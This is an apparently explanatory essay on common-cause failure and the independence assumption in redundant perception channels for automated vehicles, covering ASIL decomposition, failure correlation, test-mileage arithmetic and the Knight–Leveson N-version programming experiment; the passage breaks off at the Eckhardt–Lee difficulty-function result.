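# Independence Assumptions and Common-Cause Failure in Safety Arguments for Autonomous Systems

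## What does a decomposed safety argument assume about independence?

Engineers usually divide the computation that drives an automated vehicle into perception, planning and control, which run in sequence. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Planning uses that list to choose a path and a speed, and control turns these into steering, throttle and brake commands. Errors in one stage can therefore affect the stages after it. If perception fails to report a pedestrian, the planner will not brake for that pedestrian, however good it is.

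A manufacturer that wants to put such a vehicle on the road has to justify calling it safe, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument that starts from a claim such as "the vehicle does not hit stopped cars in its lane", divides it into smaller claims about parts of the system, and supports each of those with test results, analyses and reviews. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, ties compliance with the main automotive safety standard to such evidence and an accepted safety case; verbal statements are not enough. The smaller claims are easier to support than the large one, but together they must establish it. When several redundant parts share one claim, whether the argument holds depends on how those parts fail together.

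### Channels and votes

Many older vehicle functions could deal with a fault by switching off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes this as a tacit assumption of the standard that does not hold for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating after a failure. Designers therefore use redundancy, which means having two or more channels for one task. A channel is a complete path from sensor to output that can do the task by itself. A camera, for example, needs its own detection software and its own brake request to count as a channel.

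Channels will sometimes disagree, so the designer needs a voting rule. Suppose each channel misses an obstacle with probability *p* and reports one on an empty road with probability *q*. If the channels err independently, the common voting rules have these error probabilities.

| Rule | The car brakes when | Missed obstacle | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | the channel reports an obstacle | *p* | *q* |
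| One-out-of-two | either channel does | *p*² | 2*q* − *q*² |
| Two-out-of-two | both channels do | 2*p* − *p*² | *q*² |
| Two-out-of-three | at least two channels do | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ |

With *p* and *q* both at one in a thousand, the one-out-of-two rule cuts missed obstacles to one in a million but nearly doubles the false alarms. Two-out-of-two does the reverse. Two-out-of-three reduces both errors to about three in a million but needs a third channel. False alarms also affect safety, since an unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

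Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks elsewhere. They show with a small example how much the independence assumption is worth. Suppose that a camera, a lidar and a radar meet 1,000 representative pedestrians, and that the three sensors miss none, one and two of them. After a Bayesian correction, so that zero observed misses do not become a probability of zero, the estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. A two-out-of-three voter fails when at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian:

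*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

BMW would need about 100,000 pedestrian encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the finished system as a black box, whereas the calculation needs 1,000. This hundredfold reduction comes from the design together with the assumption that the sensors' misses are independent. The example's justification for assuming independence "in this first analysis" is that the sensors work on different physical principles.

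### ASIL decomposition

Redundancy also reduces development effort, under rules set by ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). Engineers rate every hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still avert the harm). The three ratings determine either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, or the label QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary good practice is enough. In the table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan et al., 2026), only the worst rating on all three scales leads to ASIL D.

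The safety requirement that guards against a hazard takes the hazard's ASIL, and the requirements that engineers derive from it normally inherit the same grade. Decomposition allows lower grades. Engineers replace the requirement with two redundant ones and allocate these to separate elements of the design. They must show that each element can fulfil the original requirement alone and that the elements are sufficiently independent of each other. They may then lower the grades, but only in fixed combinations. A requirement at ASIL D may become C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D). The letter in parentheses is the ASIL of the original safety goal, so for B(D) a developer applies the measures for ASIL B on behalf of a goal at ASIL D. That letter stays the same if the requirement is decomposed again. For example, C(D) can become B(D) + A(D) in the table of splits that No Magic, a maker of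 engineering software, publishes for its users.

Decomposition requires each element to suffice alone, which is easy to overlook. If a camera identifies an object, a radar measures its distance, and the decision to brake needs both, the two sensors form one channel and neither sensor's ASIL may be lowered. Werling and colleagues locate this requirement in clause 5.4.4 of the standard's Part 9. The elements must also be sufficiently independent. If they are not, the redundant requirements inherit the initial ASIL, as Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, and a planned B(D) + B(D) reverts to two channels at D.

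That reversal is expensive. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018), in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, use a rough cost scale on which development costs 20 units at ASIL B and 50 at ASIL D, so two channels cost 40 units at B and 100 at D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) also gives reasons for decomposition other than cost. Some elements are too complex to meet a high ASIL at all, and the makers of others never followed ISO 26262. A large neural network may well fit both descriptions.

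Engineers sometimes abbreviate the splits to "B plus B equals D". Parker and colleagues explain that QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and that a split is valid if its numbers add up to at least the hazard's number. This resembles adding logarithms. If each step up the scale stood for a tenfold lower chance of failure, adding the numbers would multiply the probabilities, which would be correct for statistically independent failures.

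But an ASIL grades how strict the specification, review and testing have to be, not the probability of failure. It mainly targets systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in the specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. According to Werling and colleagues, software safety depends on prescribed processes because there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Two ASIL B channels have each been through the B-level process, but this doesn't establish a failure probability for either channel that could be multiplied with the other's.

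Another of BMW's examples, with figures chosen for clarity over realism, makes the gap visible. A car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the way. The situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, a vehicle that fails to react always hits the obstacle, one such crash in ten is fatal, and the manufacturer allows one death from this cause in 10⁹ hours. The system may then fail in at most

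10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, which comes to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of driving. The same paper gives 10⁻⁸ per hour as the target that ISO 26262 sets for hardware at ASIL D. Yet the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability put this requirement at ASIL B.

Hardware targets of that kind are numerical, and decomposition does not change them. ISO notes in its vocabulary that decomposition does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failures, such as a component wearing out. Confirmation measures (the reviews, audits and assessments that check the safety work) also stay at the level of the original goal. D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in writing the standard, report in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that industry has applied the method in ways not fully consistent with its intent. One example is a "modified" ASIL algebra for assembling a high-grade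 system from parts that already have grades.

The Japanese engineering blog post *ASILデコンポジション (2)* (sakurai, 2018) gives the example of a control unit that must never send an unintended "on" signal while the car is moving, a requirement at ASIL D. The designer adds a simple hardware circuit that can cut the signal, then assigns D(D) to the circuit and QM(D) to the microcontroller. The microcontroller can keep its existing software, but its hardware must still meet the failure-rate targets for ASIL D, for which the post cites clause 5.4.5.

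### Independence and freedom from interference

The certification company exida explains independence and related terms using the definitions in the standard's first edition. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event triggers faults in several elements at once. Freedom from interference means that no cascading failure between the elements leads to the violation of a safety goal. Independence is a stronger property because it also excludes common-cause failures that lead to such a violation. Two programs may be free from interference because they run on processors that cannot corrupt each other's memory, but both will still stop if their shared power supply fails.

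The standard groups cascading and common-cause failures together as dependent failures, and its definition of these is a statement about probability. In the wording that Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* reproduces, the probability that they occur together or in succession is not "the simple product of the unconditional probabilities". With *A* and *B* for the failures of two channels, independence in the statistical sense is exactly the case in which the product does work:

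P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*)

Engineers establish independence qualitatively, through a dependent failure analysis. They search for single events or causes that could defeat the independence or freedom from interference between given elements and so violate a safety requirement. The analysis usually produces a list of candidate causes with a countermeasure for each. A clean list is useful evidence that competent people looked for a shared cause and found none, but it doesn't give a value for P(*A* and *B*). ISO's definition of decomposition doesn't give a number for "sufficient" either.

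*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) sketches a design in which each type of sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns raw data into features, and all encoders feed one shared internal representation. The paper likens the separation of the encoders to the standard's requirement for freedom from common-cause failures. However, the encoders are only the first stage, and everything after them is shared, so they are not independent channels. In the outlined implementation, even the first stage is partly shared, because the lidar points are projected onto the camera's image plane and a single network processes the fused image. The paper leaves the verification of independence to future work.

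### Faults and functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), deals with malfunction. The scope of Part 9, which contains both decomposition and dependent failure analysis, explicitly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are limits of performance or specification that are dangerous even without a fault. For example, a detector has a functional insufficiency if it runs exactly as built but overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes, whereas a cracked lens is a fault.

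Learned perception fails mostly in the second way because of how engineers build it. They supply examples of pedestrians rather than a description of what one looks like. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the view that engineers can fully specify such a subsystem only by defining its training set, whereas ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a specification for everything. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most one metre along the road. Intensive testing will always find cases that violate it. Developers can make these cases rarer, but they have no faulty line of code to correct or part to replace, and the standard's approach is to resolve every identified error. The experts in BMW's example placed the main uncertainties in the tracking modules of the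 individual sensors and treated the brake voter as deterministic because it is simple.

This is a problem for an independence argument because exida describes a common cause as an event that triggers a *fault* in several elements. Suppose a camera network and a radar network both miss an oddly shaped trailer, although they share no power supply, processor or code and every part of both is working. An analysis that follows the definitions strictly would identify no common cause. One could stretch the word "fault" to cover the trailer, but ISO 21448 opposes treating insufficiencies as equivalent to faults because the two need different measures. Sari and Reuss therefore propose extending dependent failure analysis to cover such technological shortcomings.

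Insufficiencies can also prevent decomposition. Clause 5.4.4 requires each channel to comply with the initial requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues conclude that none does, because every perception channel will sometimes miss something, so the channels in their example must keep their original ASIL despite the redundancy. They regard this as a limitation of the standard, because the redundant design does keep a software error in one channel from reaching the brakes. (ISO lists Part 9 as due for revision.) Although BMW's example takes no ASIL reduction, its first estimate of the risk still multiplies the three channels' failure probabilities, which assumes that the channels fail independently.

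### A two-channel obstacle detector

Engineers can specify each part of such a system with a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's inputs with a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption does. The contract for a braking module might assume that the module receives a warning of any obstacle while the obstacle is still at least 60 metres away, and guarantee that the car then stops in time. If the upstream detector's contract guarantees that warning, engineers can combine the two contracts into one for the whole chain without analysing the chain as a single object. With two redundant detectors, the assumption becomes that at least one of them gives the warning, but the contract doesn't specify how often both fail to do so.

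Suppose a car has one ASIL D requirement, which is to brake for any stationary obstacle in its lane. Its camera channel consists of a camera, a neural network that finds obstacles in the image, a tracker and a check of the stopping distance. Its radar channel has the same stages, with a separate network for the radar returns. The channels are combined one-out-of-two, so the car brakes if either channel requests it, and the designers accept the extra false alarms. They want to develop both channels at ASIL B(D), so they must show that the channels are sufficiently independent. On BMW's reading of clause 5.4.4, B(D) also requires more than a perception channel can deliver.

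Suppose that, when tested separately, the camera and radar channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000. Let *C* = 1 when the camera channel misses an obstacle and *R* = 1 when the radar channel does. If *C* and *R* are statistically independent, the car fails to brake for one obstacle in a million. If the radar channel misses exactly the obstacles that the camera channel misses, the car fails to brake for one in 1,000, and the second channel adds only false alarms. The separate tests would give the same results in both cases.

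## How much does a small correlation cost?

Most real pairs of channels fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. The degree of dependence matters for testing as well as safety, because if the channels are independent, a developer can test each one separately and skip a whole-vehicle test that would be impractical to complete.

### Testing two channels instead of one car

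Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, where a trial may be a kilometre of driving or one encounter with an obstacle. Its chance of completing *N* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᴺᵖ, which is about 5% when *N* = 3/*p*. A developer who sees no failure in 3/*p* trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below *p*. Any failure during the test increases the number of trials needed to make the same claim.

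Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, apply this rule to German roads, where there was about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. On their most favourable assumptions, automated cars should be ten times safer than that, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. Perception may therefore cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres, and the developer needs 15 billion kilometres without one. At one camera image every ten metres, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images. At the German minimum wage, this would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. Werling and colleagues call it the "Approval Trap" when a manufacturer builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it.

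If a system has two independent channels, each may fail once in about 70,000 kilometres, because the chance of both failing in the same kilometre is then one in 5 billion. Demonstrating this rate for both channels with 95% joint confidence takes about 260,000 failure-free kilometres per channel. The total test distance falls by a factor of almost 29,000.

Weast (2020) made the same argument in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*. He was then an engineer at Intel and a vice-president at its subsidiary Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. He estimates that a human driver has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of causing an injury accident in an hour of driving. Suppose two independent sensing channels each fail with this probability in an hour, and every sensing failure leads to a crash. The probability that both fail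 in the same hour is then 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, 50,000 times lower than for one channel.

Weast then sets a goal of one dangerous sensing failure in 10⁷ hours. A single channel would have to meet that goal directly. With two independent channels, he argues, one failure in 10⁴ hours each will do, since the product is one in 10⁸, and a fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate this in a few months. (The paper calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but its own figures give 2,000.)

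Calculations like these depend on the length of a trial. Gottschalk and colleagues count failures per kilometre. If they had counted per ten metres, the same formula would have required a tenth of the driving for the same car. But the shorter trial requires a stronger assumption, that a failure in one ten-metre stretch is independent of a failure in the next. Mud on a lens violates this assumption because it stays there for longer than ten metres. Weast's trial is an hour, so he treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. An encounter with an obstacle is a more natural unit, because the danger arises when both channels miss the same obstacle.

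Mobileye has built its product around this argument. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company developed one car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar, and each channel builds a complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye says that tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate a channel, whereas a car that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. On its page about safety methodology, Mobileye writes that splitting the system by sensor type "increases the 'independence'" and that the probability of missing a critical object is therefore the product of the two channels' individual probabilities. Different sensors may well make the failures less dependent, but the product is correct only if the failures are fully independent.

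Mobileye's more recent design has three subsystems and a rule it calls Primary-Guardian-Fallback. In the company's example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. For a decision such as whether to brake, the rule is the same as a two-out-of-three vote. A vote does not work for the position of a lane, since three sensors can give three different positions. The guardian therefore checks whether the primary's output is valid, and if it isn't, the car uses the fallback.

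According to a 2025 Driving Vision News report on a talk by chief executive Amnon Shashua, the rule is meant to ensure that any failure involves at least two subsystems. It achieves this no matter how the errors are related, but the probability of such a failure depends on that relationship. A set of Mobileye slides gives a probability of order *ε*² when each sensor errs with probability at most *ε*, on the stated condition that the errors are independent. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) adds that a long mean time between failures is critical but not sufficient, because the system must also eliminate unreasonable risk. This further requirement does not remove the independence assumption.

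### The formula for joint failure

Let the camera and radar channels both fail with probability *p*. The variables *C* and *R*, which record a failure as 1, then each have mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Their covariance is P(both fail) − *p*², the amount by which joint failure exceeds what independence predicts. The failure correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which for equal channels is simply the variance:

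ρ = [P(both fail) − *p*²] ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Rearranged, this becomes

P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

For a good channel, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the correlation adds about ρ*p*. This exceeds *p*² when ρ exceeds *p*. In Weast's example, that threshold is ρ = 0.00002, which most statisticians would report as zero. The table shows his example recalculated for several correlations.

| Correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Gain over one channel |
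|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50,000-fold |
| 0.00002 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 980-fold |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |
| 0.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7-fold |

The last row is there because Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6 between even the most diverse networks they trained on simple image tasks. Those networks made errors far more often than a driving system is allowed to, so the figure may not apply to driving systems. Gottschalk and colleagues also say that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

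When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 can make one channel much more likely to fail where the other has failed. If the camera and radar channels each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have correlation ρ, the radar channel fails on a fraction *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) of the obstacles that the camera channel has missed. In Weast's example the radar channel fails in 0.002% of all trials, but at ρ = 0.01 it fails in about 1% of those in which the camera channel has failed, which is about 500 times its usual rate. The correlation sounds negligible because people are used to judging correlations by how well one quantity predicts another, and the radar channel still works in about 99% of the trials in which the camera channel has failed.

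Once ρ is much larger than *p*, the gain from the second channel is close to 1/ρ, however good the channels are. Making both channels ten times better then makes the pair only ten times better, whereas it would make an independent pair 100 times better. Under Weast's testing plan, two channels that each fail once in 10⁴ hours would fail together about once in 10⁶ hours if ρ = 0.01, missing his goal by a factor of ten. Earlier in the paper, he notes that this rate would mean one accident every hour in a fleet of a million cars, which he thinks society might not accept.

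Adding a third channel helps less when failures are even slightly correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues consider three parallel channels, where the system fails only if all three do. They assume a correlation of 0.01 between the first two channels, and the same correlation between the third channel and the joint failure of the other two. The gain over a single channel is then about 1,000-fold. The system still needs more than a billion images, compared with 1.5 trillion for a single channel and about 1.5 million for three independent channels.

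When the channels have different failure rates, the maximum value of ρ is below 1, because the channel that fails more often must sometimes fail alone. If one channel fails once in 100,000 trials and the other once in 1,000, ρ can't exceed about 0.1. At that value, the weaker channel fails every time the stronger one does, so it adds no protection. A correlation of 0.1 might therefore mean total dependence, even if a safety case reports it as weak.

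### A shared cause in BMW's example

BMW's estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a two-out-of-three vote rested on the sensors' separate counts of misses in 1,000 encounters and on the independence assumption. Suppose now that dense spray behind lorries makes the camera and the lidar miss a pedestrian together, and that this happens once in 10,000 encounters. (The cause and its frequency are hypothetical.) Two misses defeat the vote, so the failure probability rises to

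10⁻⁴ + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

which is about ten times the original estimate. The correlation between the camera's and the lidar's misses is only about 0.07.

The chance that the spray appears in 1,000 encounters is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 10%. In about nine tests out of ten, then, the counts are the same as before, and the developer calculates 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ in good faith. The sensors' separate miss rates don't reveal the problem either, because the spray adds only one miss per 10,000 encounters to each. To have a 95% chance of seeing the spray at least once, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters. A black-box test of the whole system would need 100,000, and the spray would appear in about ten of them. Cutting the test from 100,000 encounters to 1,000 removes most of the encounters in which a cause of this kind would appear.

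Werling and colleagues examine dependence separately in their full framework.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers met this problem long before there were neural networks. Nuclear plants have redundant pumps, valves and generators, and calculations that multiplied their failure probabilities gave results too good to believe. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a simple correction, which became known as the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two components that each fail with probability *p*,

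P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

When *p* is small, the first term dominates and β has almost the same effect as ρ. With β = 0.01, Weast's two channels again fail together with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. β is practical because engineers can estimate it from maintenance records, as the share of failures that affected more than one component. Without such records, they usually score the design for physical separation, diversity and similar defences, and convert the score into a β of perhaps a few per cent.

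Both routes are harder for perception software. A type of pump may have been in service for decades in many plants, whereas a detection network changes with each update, and Weast notes that an update restarts the validation. There is also little reason to expect β to be constant. Two channels may share hardly any failures on a dry afternoon and most of them in fog, so the value depends on the weather in which the data were recorded. The basic model also cannot represent the spray in BMW's example, which disables two sensors but not the third. Later versions added parameters for such partial failures, but each parameter requires its own data.

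Even so, a rough β is better than an unstated zero. It puts a number on the dependence that a reviewer can question.

### What holds under any dependence

A developer who refuses to assume anything about dependence can still state limits, known as the Fréchet bounds. If the channels fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper bound holds because the two channels can't fail together more often than the better one fails. The lower bound is zero for reliable channels, and at that bound they would never miss the same obstacle.

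Without further evidence, then, we know only that the pair is at least as reliable as its better channel. In Weast's example, the probability that both channels fail could be anywhere from 0 to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and independence puts it at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost at the bottom of the range. For rare failures, independence is close to the best case, although engineers sometimes treat it as a neutral assumption, with errors equally likely in either direction. Channels that never failed together would have a correlation of about −0.00002, so the pair can be only slightly safer than independence implies, but it can be up to 50,000 times more likely to fail.

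The guaranteed limit on the failure probability of a two-out-of-three vote can be higher than the miss probability of a single sensor. BMW's camera, lidar and radar have estimated miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which add up to 6/1002. The vote fails only when at least two sensors miss, so its failure probability is at most half that sum, or 3/1002. It would reach that limit if every radar miss coincided with a miss by either the camera or the lidar, and those two never missed together. The limit is about 270 times the estimate under independence and three times the miss probability of the camera alone.

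### Proving that the correlation is small

One remedy is to measure ρ and show that it is small enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data this would take. Let *p*_tol be the highest failure probability allowed for the whole system. The full square-root saving lets each of two channels fail with probability √*p*_tol, but only if ρ is also no larger than about √*p*_tol. Otherwise the term ρ*p* dominates the system's failure probability.

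They then make things as easy as possible by supposing that the true correlation is zero and that the measured one is zero too. The remaining question is how wide the confidence interval around that zero is. They use a standard transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, under which the estimate has an approximately normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(*N* − 3) after *N* trials. The interval therefore reaches up to about *z*/√*N*, where *z* depends on the confidence level. Setting this equal to √*p*_tol gives

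*N* ≈ *z*² ÷ *p*_tol

Testing the whole system directly takes about 3 ÷ *p*_tol trials at 95% confidence. The values of *z*² that Gottschalk and colleagues quote run from 2.7 at 95% to 13.8 at 99.99%, against 3 to 9.2 for the direct test, so the saving disappears. Their formula is for a two-sided interval, which would make the range 3.8 to 15.1, but the quoted values are one-sided, which is appropriate because only a positive correlation is dangerous.

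In Weast's example, where each trial lasts an hour, showing that a channel's failure probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁵ takes 150,000 hours. Testing the pair directly to show that its failure probability is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ takes 7.5 billion hours. Showing that ρ is below 0.00002, which is low enough for the developer to multiply the two channel results, takes 6.8 billion hours.

The calculated *N* is reliable only as an order of magnitude, because Fisher's transformation relies on a normal approximation that is poor here. Two independent channels would be expected to fail together only about three times in the entire test, and a count that small does not follow a normal distribution. The same conclusion can be reached without the transformation, though. The only direct evidence about joint failures is a record of whether they occurred over many trials. In a one-out-of-two system, a joint failure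 is a system failure, so a test long enough to establish the joint failure rate also establishes the system's failure rate.

A more modest claim requires fewer test hours, but still as many as a direct test. To show that the joint probability is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to ρ = 0.01, Weast's developer needs 15 million hours without a joint failure, the same number that a direct test to 2 × 10⁻⁷ would require.

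The calculation assumes that the developer knows nothing about the channels except the outcomes, and that the trials are independent and representative of the roads the cars will drive on. Someone must also know the right answer in every trial. A disagreement between the camera and the radar shows that one of them is wrong, but when both miss an obstacle, their outputs agree, and only a label or another sensor can expose the error. Gottschalk and colleagues also warn that roads differ from place to place and change over time, so a correlation measured in one year or region may not hold in another.

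The definition of a failure also matters. Weast would not count a miss if the sensors lose an object for one frame out of 60, or if the object is 50 metres off the road, because neither changes what the car should do. Excluding these misses is sensible and lowers *p*, but it may also raise the correlation among the remaining failures, because brief, random misses are probably the least likely to affect both channels at once.

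Information from outside the test can reduce the amount of test driving needed. One source is recorded drives, which a developer can replay through each new version of the software instead of driving the distance again. Mobileye tests its perception software offline this way, using data its driver-assistance systems have collected over billions of miles. For joint failures, the recordings must come from cars that carried both sets of sensors. Another source is physics. Engineers who understand why a radar loses a target can identify conditions in which a camera is likely to lose it too, and a reviewer may reasonably give their analysis weight without 7 billion hours of driving.

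The same knowledge lets a developer concentrate the testing. If nearly all of a channel's failures occur in conditions that make up a thousandth of ordinary driving, then testing in those conditions and weighting the results by how often the conditions really occur could cut the required hours by a factor of nearly 1,000. That would still leave several million of the 7.5 billion hours, and the weighting works only for conditions that someone thought to include.

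## Why do separately developed systems fail on the same inputs?

Developers who can't establish independence by testing often infer it from the fact that separate teams built the two channels without consulting each other. Software engineers began to rely on this reasoning in the 1970s, but an experiment in the 1980s cast serious doubt on it. The theory that explains the result applies to any two systems built for the same task, including perception channels.

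### N-version programming

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, a way to protect a computer system against mistakes in its software. Several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating. The system runs all the programs on each input and uses the output most of them give. Three copies of one program would protect against a faulty processor but not against a programming mistake, because every copy would contain it. Chen and Avizienis hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

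Engineers soon put two-version designs into service. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention the Airbus A310's slat and flap control system, which disconnects if the outputs of two programs differ too much, and Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. Neither check detects an error that both programs make. Some advocates also expected to save money because voting on the outputs would make up for less reliable programs, and one suggested buying the programs from hobbyists by mail order.

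Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming was that developing versions separately would make similar errors in two of them unlikely. Knight and Leveson point out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990) that nobody can test "unlikely" without a number. They instead tested statistical independence, which has an exact definition and which some practitioners were already assuming.

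### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The decision depended on 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it.

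Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

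Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about one input in 1,400. If the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on 127 of the million inputs, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

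Some pairs of versions were as dependent as their failure rates allowed. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two versions failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these values. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, each time on an input that also made the first program fail.

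Similar faults don't always make programs fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs also sometimes made them fail on the same inputs, according to Knight and Leveson's reply. A list of the faults in each program is therefore a poor guide to how often the programs will fail together.

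### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied casual classroom programming, with no required development method and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

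Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average version failed on 27% of its inputs, although they conceded that the inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also objected that the six-language experiment counted identical faults and did not test whether failures were independent. The specification for that experiment was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ than the six-page specification in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

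The objection about counting faults seems right, since a voter compares only outputs. It was fair to ask whether a stricter process would make failures less correlated, and the best evidence came from a NASA-led experiment reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method that Knight and Leveson describe as close to UCLA's, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

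Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one small program, and said the result might not extend to others. They suggested that some parts of any problem may be harder than the rest. When they asked the students which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

### Difficulty functions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how programs' chance of failing together is affected when some inputs are harder than others. They considered all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the fraction that would fail on input *x*. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

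Now pick two programs at random, without letting the choice of one affect the choice of the other. This represents two teams that never speak. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². To find how often both fail in use, average this over the inputs that the system will meet:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure probability *p* of an average program, so the first term is the answer that independence would give. The second term is the variance of the difficulty from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, apart from inputs that never occur, and otherwise it is positive. When one program fails, the input is probably a difficult one, and this makes the other program more likely to fail too. The failure correlation of a randomly chosen pair is

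ρ = Var(θ) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)]

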